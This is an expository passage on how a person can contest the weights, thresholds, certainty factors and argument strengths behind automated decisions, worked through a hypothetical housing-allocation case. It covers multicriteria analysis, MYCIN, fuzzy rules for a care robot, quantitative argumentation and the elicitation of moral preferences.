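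But "every combination" includes a weight of 0.9 on local connection, which nobody at the office would defend. Suppose the office allows only weights that keep its order of priorities, with need counting at least as much as waiting time, and waiting time at least as much as local connection. A then reaches the threshold in 60% of combinations and beats B in 52%. A could fairly say that most weightings that fit the office's stated priorities would have led the office to accept A.

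The office could reply by admitting only weights within 0.05 of its present ones. A then never gets in, because the most favourable of those weights give A 59 points. So the same method yields 17%, 60% or 0%, depending on which weights are considered. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) makes this choice explicit by treating the preference information as a probability distribution over the weights. The two sides should agree on the admissible range before anyone runs the calculation. Pelegrina and Pelissari's extension adds a further judgement, since it counts a draw more heavily when its ranking gives protected groups a fairer share of the top places.

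### Weights chosen without looking at the range

A weight means little without its scale, as CK's "equal weighting" showed. People can overlook the scale when they first choose the weights. Parnell and Trainor (2009) point out that a weight should depend on both how important a criterion is and how much it varies, but that many analysts ask only about importance.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the example of a car buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer scales each criterion so that the worst car scores 0 and the best scores 10. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7.0 points. The Accord is clearly a better car, because it costs only $200 more and is best on every other criterion, but it gets 3.0 points (misprinted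 in the paper as 0.3).

Swing weighting is the usual remedy. The buyer imagines a car that is worst on every criterion and decides which single improvement, from worst to best, would be most valuable. The buyer gives that improvement 100 points, rates the others against it, and divides each rating by the total to get the weights. A $200 difference in price would presumably rank low. In Monat's calculation, fully correcting for range cuts the weight on price to 0.179, and the Accord then wins easily.

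But people tend to correct too little for the range. In two experiments, Fischer (1995), *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that direct ratings of importance ignored the range, while swing weights and trade-off judgements responded to it, but less than they should have. Monat reports Fischer's results on an index from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction): 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. A correction of 0.62 would leave the weight on price at 0.507, and the Cavalier would still win, by 5.07 points to 4.94.

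Monat therefore prefers to fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst values the decision-maker can imagine, and then to use plain importance weights. In A's case, if 0 and 100 stand for the least and greatest need the office could ever encounter, and this year's applicants all score between 70 and 80, then they differ little in need, and need should separate them only slightly. If the office instead set the ends from this year's applicants, a trivial difference in need could decide who gets a home. A should ask how the office fixed the ends of each scale, and what question the person who chose the weights was answering.

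It also helps to restate a weight as an exchange. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another. Under the office's weights, 10 points of need are worth 25 points of local connection. If an overcrowded flat earns 10 points of need and five years in the district earns 25 points of local connection, councillors can debate whether the two should count equally.

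### Fitted weights on criteria that overlap

When an analyst has fitted the weights to past decisions, one weight viewed alone can be misleading even if the scale is clear. Suppose the formula includes both time on the housing register and time since first enquiry, and the two scores are identical for every applicant in the old files. Weights of 0.3 and 0 then give the same totals as 0.15 and 0.15, or as 0.5 and −0.2, so the analyst can't use the data to choose between them. A critic who saw only the −0.2 would accuse the office of penalising people who enquired early, even though an extra point on both scores still adds 0.3 to the total.

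Real criteria seldom coincide exactly, but when they nearly do, adding a few files to the sample can raise one weight and lower the other while the totals barely change. A weight near zero can also lead a reader to dismiss a criterion wrongly, since the weight of a similar criterion may include its effect.

It is safer to contest the two weights together, by asking how much waiting should count in total. The split between them matters mainly for people whose two scores differ, such as someone who enquired years ago but registered last month. Versions of the formula that fit the old files equally well could produce very different totals for that person, so their case is a good one for contesting the split.

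### Whether the exact weights matter

Two papers from the 1970s seem to suggest that arguing about exact weights is mostly a waste of time. Wainer (1976) argued in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that equal weights can replace the best-fitting ones with almost no loss of accuracy. He started with a single predictor whose best weight is 0.9, with the predictor and outcome both standardized. The loss in explained variance is the square of the error in the weight, so any weight from 0.8 to 1 loses at most 0.1², or 1%. He then took k uncorrelated predictors, with best weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and set all the weights to 0.5. The paper gives the expected loss as k/96, which appears to be a slip, because averaging the squared error over that range gives k/48. For three predictors, the loss is then about 6% of the variance instead of 3%, which is still modest.

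Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described a study in which human judges and linear models predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten variables. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Models whose weights were random except for their signs, which were fixed in advance, averaged 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 that fitted weights achieved on cases not used to fit them.

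These results hold only if someone chooses relevant variables, knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and puts them on a common scale. Small samples also favour equal weights. Dawes says that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they do better on new cases. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a blog post about a similar later paper, explains that equal weights are biased but don't vary with the sample, which is a large advantage when data are few and noisy.

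Two formulas can produce highly correlated totals and still decide many cases differently. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated. If X and Y follow bell curves with equal spread and the office accepts the top half of applicants, switching formulas changes the decision for about 20% of all applicants.

The change A wants is much smaller. If scores on the three criteria are unrelated, equally spread and bell-shaped, moving 0.067 of weight from local connection to need produces totals that have a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones. The two formulas are almost identical overall, but if the top half of applicants are accepted, about 43 in every 1,000 would get a different decision, roughly half of them gaining a place and half losing one.

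Wainer and Dawes were also writing about prediction, where results can be checked against an outcome. Their finding arguably helps people who contest weights in predictive systems. If many weightings predict about equally well, an operator can't defend one merely by saying it is the most accurate, and switching to a fairer one may reduce accuracy only slightly.

Weights sometimes matter less than the people arguing over them think. Dawes recounts a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullet the police should use. Researchers asked policymakers which qualities mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally and found a bullet that was both more effective at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure than the one in use. Any positive weights would have ranked it above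 the old bullet.

### What a threshold implies about errors

Critics of Dawes objected that his correlations did not account for the harm done by mistakes, such as refusing a qualified student or admitting a marginal one. Dawes replied that most schools have a fixed number of places and only need the best ranking. That is reasonable when places are fixed, but an operator who can choose how many people to accept has to set a threshold, and the natural basis for it is the harm done by each kind of error.

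Suppose the office predicts the probability p that an applicant will keep up with the rent. Let a be the cost of wrongly accepting someone who falls behind, and r the cost of wrongly refusing someone who would have paid. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and refusing has an expected cost of pr. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

p > a / (a + r)

If the office considers a wrong acceptance four times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold should be 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8.

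A critic can work backwards from a threshold to the relative weight it gives each kind of error. A threshold of t implies that a wrong acceptance is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a wrong refusal. So an office that requires a 90% chance of payment is treating one tenant in arrears as nine times as bad as one reliable family left without a home. If officials believe the ratio should be four, they ought to lower the threshold to 0.8, even if every forecast is accurate.

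The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, that correct decisions involve no loss, and that a home is available for everyone who passes. It doesn't apply directly to the housing office's threshold of 60, which is a number of points, not a probability. To justify 60 with the formula, the office would first have to say what would count as wrongly accepting someone with 61 points.

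## Contesting rule certainties and the strength of arguments

The housing office's formula adds up points, so A can calculate with one division how much a weight has to change to reverse the decision. Systems that use rules or arguments combine their numbers differently, and whether changing one number reverses a decision can depend on which other rules apply to the case.

### What a certainty factor measures

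Certainty factors come from MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to help doctors identify bacterial infections and choose antibiotics. Medical experts gave each of MYCIN's several hundred rules a certainty factor, which was negative if the rule's conditions counted against its conclusion.

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who devised certainty factors, defined a positive one as the share of the existing doubt that the evidence removes. Suppose 40% of all applicants to the housing office are in urgent need, which leaves 60% doubt about any one of them. If 70% of applicants with notice to leave are in urgent need, the notice halves the doubt to 30%, so its certainty factor is 0.5.

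The same idea explains how MYCIN combined two rules that supported one conclusion. If the first rule removes a share a of the doubt, 1 − a remains. The second removes a share b of what remains, so together they remove

a + b(1 − a)

Rules that contribute 0.5 and 0.4 therefore combine to give 0.7.

When evidence supports a conclusion, the certainty factor measures how much of the doubt the evidence removes, not how probable the conclusion is. J. Barclay Adams showed in 1976 that the less probable of two conclusions can therefore have the higher factor. If a test result raises the probability of one infection from 0.8 to 0.9, it removes half the doubt, which gives a factor of 0.5. If it also raises the probability of a second infection from 0.2 to 0.8, it removes three quarters of the doubt, which gives a factor of 0.75, although the second infection is still less likely.

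A critic can use this to check a rule's certainty. An office might defend a certainty of 0.8 by pointing out that 80% of people with notice to leave are in urgent need. But if 40% of all applicants are in urgent need anyway, the notice reduces the doubt from 60% to 20%, which is a reduction of only two thirds, so the certainty should be 0.67 by the original definition.

Adams also showed that the combining formula agrees with probability theory only if the two pieces of evidence meet certain independence conditions. A notice to leave and a court order for eviction often result from the same dispute, so a program that combines them as if they were independent will assign too much certainty to its conclusion.

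The practical effect of such errors is less clear. Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book, *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, describes a test in which researchers rounded MYCIN's certainty factors to increasingly coarse scales and reran cases. The recommended treatment seldom changed, even when the scales were quite coarse. One likely reason is that a single treatment covers several possible infections, so their exact order often doesn't matter. A housing office that compares a single number with a cut-off has less room for error.

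### When one rule backs up another

Suppose the office has refined its rule about notice to leave. The rule now has a certainty of 0.8 and two conditions: the applicant has received valid notice and has nowhere else to go. The office treats each condition as true to some degree. Applicant G's notice is valid to degree 0.9, because the date is hard to read, and G has nowhere else to go to degree 0.7, because a sister might help for a while. The office houses anyone whose urgency is at least 0.5 before everyone else. Applicant A, whose urgency is below 0.5, thinks the certainty of 0.8 is too high.

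When a rule requires all its conditions to hold, a common method multiplies the truth value of the least true condition by the rule's certainty. For G this gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so G counts as urgent. If no other rule applies, G stops counting as urgent once the certainty falls below 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.714. A might well persuade the office to lower it that far.

Suppose a second rule, about medical conditions that the applicant's current home makes worse, contributes 0.3 for G. Under MYCIN's formula, the total is 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.44, or about 0.69. To bring the total below 0.5, A must cut the first rule's contribution below 0.286, which requires a certainty below about 0.41.

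| What A disputes | Present value | Limit with the first rule alone | Limit with the second rule as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the first rule | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.408 |
| G has nowhere else to go | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.357 |
| G's notice is valid | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.357 |

Rules that support the same conclusion reinforce each other, so a certainty that looks decisive when A reads one rule alone may be far from decisive in the full system. If a third rule also contributed 0.3, the second and third together would give 0.51, and G would remain urgent even if the office deleted the first rule.

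A may do better to contest several certainties at once. With the first two rules in place, cutting both certainties by a third is just enough to make G non-urgent, whereas the first alone would have to be cut by almost half. But A would then need an argument that applies to both rules, for example that the officials who wrote them overestimated urgency in general.

These results depend on how the office combines its rules. If it used only the strongest rule for each conclusion, the second rule's 0.3 would make no difference and the limit for the first certainty would stay at 0.714. A should therefore ask for the combining method as well as the certainties.

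### A patient who refuses her medicine

Dyoub and Lisi use rules of this kind to model an ethical decision. A care robot brings a competent adult patient her medicine, and she refuses it. The robot can accept her refusal, try again later or try again now. It rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, then converts each rating into degrees of truth, so an illness may be partly medium and partly severe. Rules that use these degrees are called fuzzy rules.

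Three rules use these degrees to estimate the risk of physical harm as low, medium or high, with certainties of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Three more link the risk to an action: accept the refusal if the risk is low (0.8), try again later if it is medium (0.7), and try again now if it is high (0.9). The patient could accept all three rules for estimating risk and still contest the last action rule, whose certainty is a normative judgment about how far a danger to her health justifies pressing her to change her mind.

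To check the rules for errors, Dyoub and Lisi convert them into a fuzzy Petri net. This is a diagram in which circles represent conditions and conclusions, bars represent rules, and arrows run from each rule's conditions to its conclusion. Each circle can hold a token with a degree of truth, and each bar has the rule's certainty attached. They first split any rule that lists alternatives into separate rules, which turns the six rules into twelve. They then start from a set of conditions, apply every rule whose conditions hold, and trace which conclusions follow. The resulting map reveals four kinds of error, which could also occur in the housing office's rules:

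- A rule is missing. For example, one rule houses everyone in "band 1", but no rule ever puts anyone in band 1.
- Two rules are inconsistent, because the same facts make an applicant both urgent and not urgent.
- The rules are circular. An applicant is urgent if the office has given them priority, and the office gives priority to applicants who are urgent.
- A rule is redundant, because it repeats another or adds unnecessary conditions to it.

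None of the patient rules were missing, circular or redundant. The inconsistency check is less conclusive, since Dyoub and Lisi say that different levels of the same property, such as low and high risk, might indicate an inconsistency if both held at once.

These checks ignore the certainties, so a rule with a certainty of 0.08 would pass as easily as one with 0.8. They can still help someone contesting a certainty. If the housing office had entered its notice rule twice by mistake, MYCIN's formula would combine 0.56 with itself and give 0.81. Lowering the certainty of one copy could never make G non-urgent, because the other copy would still contribute 0.56.

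Dyoub and Lisi test the numbers separately, against a reference model they build with experts in the field. For the patient case, the reference model included the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which the original rules left out. They added this condition and the missing rule, used the reference model's certainties, and ran two tests.

In the first test, the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. The expert expected the risk to be high to a degree above 0.7. The model multiplies 0.8 by the rule's certainty of 0.9 to get 0.72, so it passes the test. It would have failed if the rule's certainty had been 0.875 or lower.

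In the second test, the illness is of medium severity (0.9), the patient's mental condition is good (0.8), and the long-term consequences are medium (0.8). The expert expected "try again later" to score above 0.7. One rule makes the risk low to degree 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A second rule combines this with the long-term consequences and multiplies the result by its own certainty of 0.8, which gives 0.512. The paper leaves out the last multiplication and reports 0.64, but the model fails the test with either value because both are below 0.7.

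Changing a single certainty cannot correct this result. Raising either rule's certainty to 1 would bring the result only to 0.64, because the other rule's certainty would still be 0.8. The product of the two rules' certainties has to exceed 0.875, which it would if both were 0.94. When one rule depends on the conclusion of another, each certainty below 1 weakens the final result, so someone who wants a stronger conclusion may have to contest every rule in the chain.

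They could also contest the expert's expectation of 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi say that a reference model can come from experts, from laypeople's moral views or from legal standards. A doctor and a patients' organisation might well write different reference models for this case, and the same certainties could pass when checked against one model and fail against the other.

The only evidence for the approach so far comes from this one simplified case, and Dyoub and Lisi had programmed only the part that estimates risk. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) reviews similar work and concludes that nobody has yet explored fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions.

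In their own example, the user chooses the numbers. A care robot should not open the curtains while its user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. The user gives each kind of clothing a degree, such as 0.5 for trousers, 0.4 for a top and 0.1 for a hat, and sets a threshold of 0.8 for being dressed. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot opens the curtains. A user who finds this too permissive can raise the threshold to 0.95 without persuading anyone. But putting on a hat would then bring the total to 1, so the robot would open them. To prevent that, the user would have to change how the program adds up the degrees.

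### Arguments that support and attack

An argument graph represents a decision as a set of arguments, some of which support or attack others. People can draw the graph by hand, and in some systems a language model writes the arguments. Each argument has a base score, which is its strength before other arguments affect it. Each link between arguments, called an edge, can also have a weight that sets how much the support or attack counts.

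Suppose the housing office replaces its formula with a graph. The argument "offer A a home" has a base score of 0.5, and the office accepts A if the argument's final strength is at least 0.5. A's need supports the argument with a strength of 0.8 and an edge weight of 0.5. A's short wait attacks it with a strength of 0.6 and an edge weight of 1. Multiplying strength by edge weight gives a support of 0.4 and an attack of 0.6.

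Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, describe several ways to combine these numbers. One is product aggregation, which subtracts each attack from 1 and multiplies the results together, does the same for the supports, and takes the second product from the first. For A this gives

(1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.4) = −0.2

A negative result lowers the base score by that proportion, and a positive one closes that proportion of the gap between the base score and 1. A's final strength is therefore 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the office refuses A. If the attack's edge weight were 0.667, the attack would equal the support at 0.4, and A's final strength would be 0.5.

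Under product aggregation, two supporting arguments of strengths a and b have a joint effect of a + b(1 − a), as in MYCIN. Weakening one argument may therefore have little effect, because others on the same side can compensate for it, just as rules can.

A different formula can alter the score without altering the smallest change needed to reverse the decision. If the office used the "quadratic energy" formula, which adds the supports, subtracts the attacks and reduces the effect of small differences, A would score 0.48 instead of 0.4. A would seem much closer to success but would still need an edge weight of 0.667 for the attack, because both formulas leave the base score unchanged only when support and attack are equal.

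### Searching for weights that give a chosen answer

Yin and colleagues define the contestability problem as finding edge weights that give a particular argument a desired strength. They consider graphs without loops, in which no argument can affect itself through others.

Yin and colleagues first work out which strengths the chosen argument can have. Its strength is highest when every support in the graph has a weight of 1 and every attack a weight of 0. It is lowest when the attacks on the chosen argument have a weight of 1 and its supports a weight of 0, while elsewhere in the graph supports have a weight of 1 and attacks a weight of 0, which makes the attackers as strong as possible. They prove that every value between these extremes is attainable. In A's graph the range is 0.2 to 0.9, so changing the edge weights could lead to either decision.

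The next step is to measure how sensitive the result is to each edge. A program increases one edge weight by a tiny amount, recalculates the final strength, and divides the change in strength by the change in weight to get the edge's gradient. In A's graph, the gradient is +0.4 for the edge from need and −0.3 for the edge from the short wait. A needs another 0.1, so A could raise the first weight by 0.25 or lower the second by 0.333.

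The sign of a gradient is harder to predict in larger graphs. For example, strengthening an attack on an attacker helps the original argument. If an edge affects the argument through several paths, some helpful and some harmful, its effect can change direction as its weight increases.

The algorithm uses the gradients to adjust all the edge weights together. When the strength is too low, it changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, raising those with positive gradients and lowering those with negative ones. It keeps every weight between 0 and 1, recalculates the strength and the gradients, and repeats until the strength is within 0.01 of the target or it has made 1,000 attempts. In A's graph, bringing the strength all the way to 0.5 would raise the weight on need from 0.5 to 0.66 and lower the weight on the short wait from 1 to 0.88.

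To test the algorithm, Yin and colleagues generated random graphs that resembled the ones recommendation systems use, with 10 to 100 arguments and about as many edges. They made 100 graphs of each size and tried three formulas for combining strengths. The algorithm reached the target every time. When it got stuck, they restarted it from different weights, and it never needed more than four attempts. It also succeeded every time on graphs shaped like small neural networks, with up to 904 edges. The slowest group of these graphs took 12.5 seconds on average.

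Each target in the first experiment was halfway between the lowest and highest attainable strengths, so a solution always existed. The results show that the search works on graphs of this kind, but not that people would find the new weights reasonable. Yin and colleagues leave tests with users and real systems to future work.

The paper's example shows why users should first check what range of ratings the edge weights can produce. A graph rates a film at 0.827, and a user thinks it deserves 0.3. Setting the most influential edge, from the film's acting, to zero lowers the rating only to 0.802. By the paper's figures, removing both supporting arguments and giving the one attacking argument its full weight would still leave the rating at about 0.78. The user can't get 0.3 by changing edge weights, and would have to contest the film's high base score or add new criticisms.

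The main objection to the algorithm is that it finds weights that produce a desired answer but gives no reason to adopt them. It would work just as well for someone who wanted A's score reduced to 0.3. If A took the results to the housing office, an official could fairly ask why need should be weighted 0.66 and a short wait 0.88, and A could answer only that these weights would get A a home. The algorithm also changes both weights, even though A may object to only one.

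A could use the gradients without accepting the algorithm's solution, and contest only the edge A has the better argument against. A could also add an argument to the graph and leave the weights alone, an approach that Yin and colleagues mention in earlier work on checking factual claims. Suppose A spent two years in hospital and couldn't register. If this argument has a strength of one third and attacks the argument about A's short wait with full edge weight, the short wait falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and A reaches 0.5. The office then has a reason for the change that it can also apply to other people who were in hospital.

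### Changing the arguments instead of the edges

*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes to base scores instead of edge weights. The user specifies how certain arguments should rank by final strength and which base scores may change. In the paper's credit example, the bank accepts an application only if the argument for acceptance ends up stronger than the argument for rejection, and the user may change the base scores of two arguments that affect them. The best explanation has the smallest total change to the base scores.

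Applying the same idea to A's graph, with the edge weights fixed, shows that raising the base score of "offer A a home" from 0.5 to 0.625 would be enough, as would lowering the strength of A's short wait from 0.6 to 0.4. Changing A's need alone could not be enough, because its strength would have to be 1.2.

Lowering the strength of the short wait argument is a way to dispute a fact, which A could settle with a dated letter, while lowering the argument's edge weight is a way to dispute how much waiting should matter. Yin and colleagues draw a similar distinction, describing base scores as prior belief in an argument and edge weights as its relevance to the discussion.

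Kampik and colleagues tested a search method on random graphs with several layers, trying to put the arguments in the last layer in a chosen order. When the method could change only the first layer, it succeeded in 0 to 3% of graphs, depending on their shape. It succeeded in 24 to 87% when it could change only the middle layers, and in 99 to 100% when it could change every layer. A failure could mean either that no solution existed or that the search missed one.

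A system would normally enter the facts of a case in the first layer. If real graphs behaved like these random ones, people who could correct only their own data would rarely get the ranking they wanted. This may well not apply in practice, since designers don't choose arguments at random and most people contest one decision rather than a ranking of up to eight arguments.

The search also looks for any solution, without trying to minimize the total change. Even a reliable small change may be hard to find by trial and error because, as Kampik and colleagues note, increasing a base score by 0.1 might help an argument while increasing it by 0.11 harms it.

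### Weights on facts but not on principles

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) give weights only to facts, not to ethical principles. The principles are assumptions that other arguments can attack, and rules combine them with facts to recommend actions. An attack gets its weight from the facts supporting it, and in the version they programmed, it is only as strong as the weakest of those facts.

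Principles often conflict, so the user sets an inconsistency budget, which limits how much conflict to overlook. The program can ignore attacks within the budget and then looks for sets of arguments that can stand together. Suppose argument p attacks q with weight 2, q attacks r with weight 1, and r attacks p with weight 4. No set is stable unless the user ignores at least one attack:

| Attack ignored | Cost | Arguments left standing |
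|---|---|---|
| q on r | 1 | q and r |
| p on q | 2 | p and q |
| r on p | 4 | p and r |

With a budget of 3, only the first two results are available. The numbers come from the paper's example, in which both smaller attacks are ignored, although ignoring either one is enough. Baldi and colleagues want the program to list the possible resolutions and the budget each one needs, and leave the choice to a person.

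Someone who disagrees with the outcome can contest the weight of a fact, the budget, or the choice between the remaining sets, but not the weight of a principle, because principles have none. This may suit cases where people share principles but disagree about the facts. It is less helpful to A, who agrees with the office about the facts but thinks local connection counts for too much. A would have to object to the person who chose between the sets, and that person may not have recorded a reason.

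The weights on facts can also contain value judgements, as the housing office's need scores do. If a program gives a patient's illness a weight of 5, someone has decided how bad an illness must be to get a 5.

### Two weights for one reason

All these methods give each reason a single weight at a time. The philosopher Chris Tucker argues that a reason has two. Its justifying weight is how strongly it helps to make an option permissible, and its requiring weight is how strongly it helps to make the alternative impermissible. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this theory into an argument graph. One option is permissible compared with another if its total justifying weight is at least as great as the other's total requiring weight. An option must pass this test against every alternative to be permissible overall.

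In Tucker's example, a passer-by could save a child from a burning building but would be badly burned. The child's life gives saving the child a justifying weight and a requiring weight of 100 each. Avoiding the burns gives staying outside a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 0. Staying outside is permissible because its justifying weight of 500 is more than the requiring weight of 100 for saving the child. Saving the child is also permissible because its justifying weight of 100 is more than the requiring weight of 0 for staying outside. If each reason had only one weight, comparing 500 with 100 would suggest that the passer-by ought to stay outside, which hardly anyone believes.

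Yu and colleagues also apply the method to a judge who has to decide where a child will live. They chose the numbers for illustration and don't claim that Tucker's theory is a theory of law. In a direct comparison, the child's closer bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the better schools near the mother have weights of 6 and 2. Custody with either parent is permissible, because each reason's justifying weight is at least as great as the other's requiring weight (7 against 2, and 6 against 3).

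Now suppose one parent asks for shared custody. The parents' ability to cooperate gives this option a justifying weight of 1 and a requiring weight of 4. The father's and mother's reasons against it have requiring weights of 3 and 2. Both exceed the option's justifying weight of 1, so shared custody is impermissible. Sole custody with either parent remains permissible because each has a justifying weight of 5 against shared custody, which exceeds shared custody's requiring weight of 4. The judge then chooses the father because the margin is wider for his case against the mother's (7 − 2 = 5) than for hers against his (6 − 3 = 3).

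A parent who wants shared custody has to specify which weight of cooperation to change, not just say that "cooperation should count for more". Raising its justifying weight from 1 to 3 makes shared custody permissible. Raising its requiring weight from 4 to 6 instead would make sole custody with either parent impermissible while shared custody stayed impermissible, leaving the judge with no permissible option.

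The extra precision requires more weights. This small case has only three reasons and three options but needs twelve weights, because each reason has two, which can differ between comparisons. The bond with the father, for example, has a justifying weight of 7 against custody with the mother but 5 against shared custody. Yu and colleagues study a condition under which a reason keeps the same weights in every comparison, which would leave fewer numbers to dispute. The custody example doesn't meet this condition, so a parent could reasonably ask the judge why the bond counts for less when the alternative is shared custody.

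## Setting a new value and testing what else it changes

A knows that moving 0.067 of weight from local connection to need would be enough to reach the housing office's threshold. To persuade the office to make this change, A needs an argument that would still be good if it came from someone who already had a home.

### What supports a new number

If the parameter is an estimate, the argument for a new value should consist of evidence. If thirty of the hundred tenants forecast to have a 10% chance of falling behind on the rent do fall behind, the best replacement is 30%, though a sample of that size is also compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 39%. The office should check that next year's tenants will resemble those hundred, and update the figure again when it has more data.

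Evidence can support changing a normative input without determining its exact value. A could point to a published policy that puts need first, and add that 25 points of local connection currently make up for 10 points of need. This is a reason to choose a value below 0.2, but it supports 0.15 about as well as 0.1. Somebody has to choose within that range, so A's case also depends on a legitimate procedure. A body with the authority to decide must hear the people affected and record why it chose one value over the others.

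Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about ("Your total was 56"), from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that decision subjects should receive both, and claim that justifications shape whether people accept or contest a decision. Their position paper does not test this claim.

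The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer developed the distinction into a procedure in two 2021 papers, *Beyond explainability* and *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions*. In their procedure, the operator must justify a decision by citing a norm, which is a definition of a good decision that does not depend on the system, and showing that the norm applies to the case. A person challenges a decision by citing a norm that it breaks. The housing office therefore can't defend the 0.2 weight by showing that it applied the weight correctly.

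The procedure needs fully specified norms, such as "An applicant whose need is at least 20 points higher comes first, whatever the other scores." This norm would settle the dispute between A and B, whose need scores differ by 25. "Need comes first" is too vague, because A and the office could both cite it.

This demand is hard to meet. Somebody has to choose the 20-point threshold, so specifying the norm moves part of the dispute from the weights to the norm. Councils also leave their aims vague on purpose, because councillors who disagree about local connection can all vote for "need comes first". Still, a threshold of 20 points is easier to debate in public than a weight of 0.2, and even a partly specified norm can be enough to settle the clear cases.

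### Asking people for weights

Direct rating is the simplest way to get weights from people. Each councillor rates the importance of every criterion from 0 to 10, and the office divides each rating by the sum of that councillor's ratings. Ratings of 10, 6 and 4 give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Fischer's experiments showed that people who rate importance directly tend to ignore the range of the scale. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people also gave a criterion more total weight when it was split into several, so a form that lists overcrowding and illness separately will probably lead to more weight for need than a form with a single line for it. Averaging the ratings also rewards exaggeration. If four councillors want 0.2 for local connection and a fifth wants 0.15, the average is 0.19, but the fifth can pull it down to 0.16 by claiming to want zero.

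The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, compares criteria two at a time. A councillor says how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose she considers need twice as important as waiting time, waiting time twice as important as local connection, and need four times as important as local connection. These answers are perfectly consistent and give weights of 4/7 for need, 2/7 for waiting time and 1/7 for local connection. Under those weights, A scores exactly 60.

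Suppose another councillor answers 3 to all three questions. His first two answers imply that need is nine times as important as local connection, but his third answer says three times. One common method takes the geometric mean of each criterion's three ratios, counting its ratio to itself as 1. For need, this is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 3, or 2.08. The means for waiting time and local connection are 1 and 0.48, and dividing each mean by the total gives weights of about 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. Saaty also defined a consistency ratio, which is 0 for perfectly consistent answers. Here it is about 0.12, above the usual limit of 0.1, so the office should ask the councillor to reconsider his answers.

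The check catches contradictions, but a councillor can answer consistently and still misjudge importance. The scale's wording also matters. Saaty labels 3 as "moderate" importance. With only two criteria, a councillor who picks that word gives one of them a weight of 0.75, which may be more than she meant. The number of questions also grows quickly, from 3 for three criteria to 45 for ten.

### Learning weights from judged cases

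People may find it easier to judge cases than to state weights. Participants can instead choose repeatedly between two applicants or patients, and a program then searches for weights that usually give the chosen person the higher total. The method assumes that people have stable preferences and that a weighted sum can represent them. Researchers have tested both assumptions on decisions about who should receive a kidney.

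For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was designing new allocation rules, and said which facts about patients should count. Participants also chose between the two patients in each of three pairs, explaining their choices as they made them. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone, and the group split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

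Ten of the 20 participants used cut-offs or other non-linear rules. Some considered whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others had heard that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, and counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Some let one fact change the importance of another, for example by counting children only if they were young. A weighted sum can't represent these views unless someone first transforms the scores. For example, no weight on years waited can express a housing councillor's view that waiting should count only after five years.

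Four participants changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while discussing it, and six were unsure of their judgements. Many chose adding up weighted features as the closest description of how they had decided. When the interviewers asked about those weights, participants could say which features counted for more but gave no precise figures. Twenty interviews can't establish how common this is in the population, but they show that a fitted weight may be far more exact than the opinion behind it.

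Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people contradict themselves. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, people answered 60 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered. In the second study, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when one patient had a clear advantage, but only 86 to 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial pairs about 10 to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult.

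If one patient is better on nearly every feature, almost any weights will predict the choice, so the answer provides little information about the weights. Pairs that force a trade-off are more informative, but people waver on them. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted models to separate sessions and found significant differences in their predictions. An office that uses this method should question people more than once and report a range for each weight. If A's smallest reversing change lies inside that range, the survey hasn't settled A's case.

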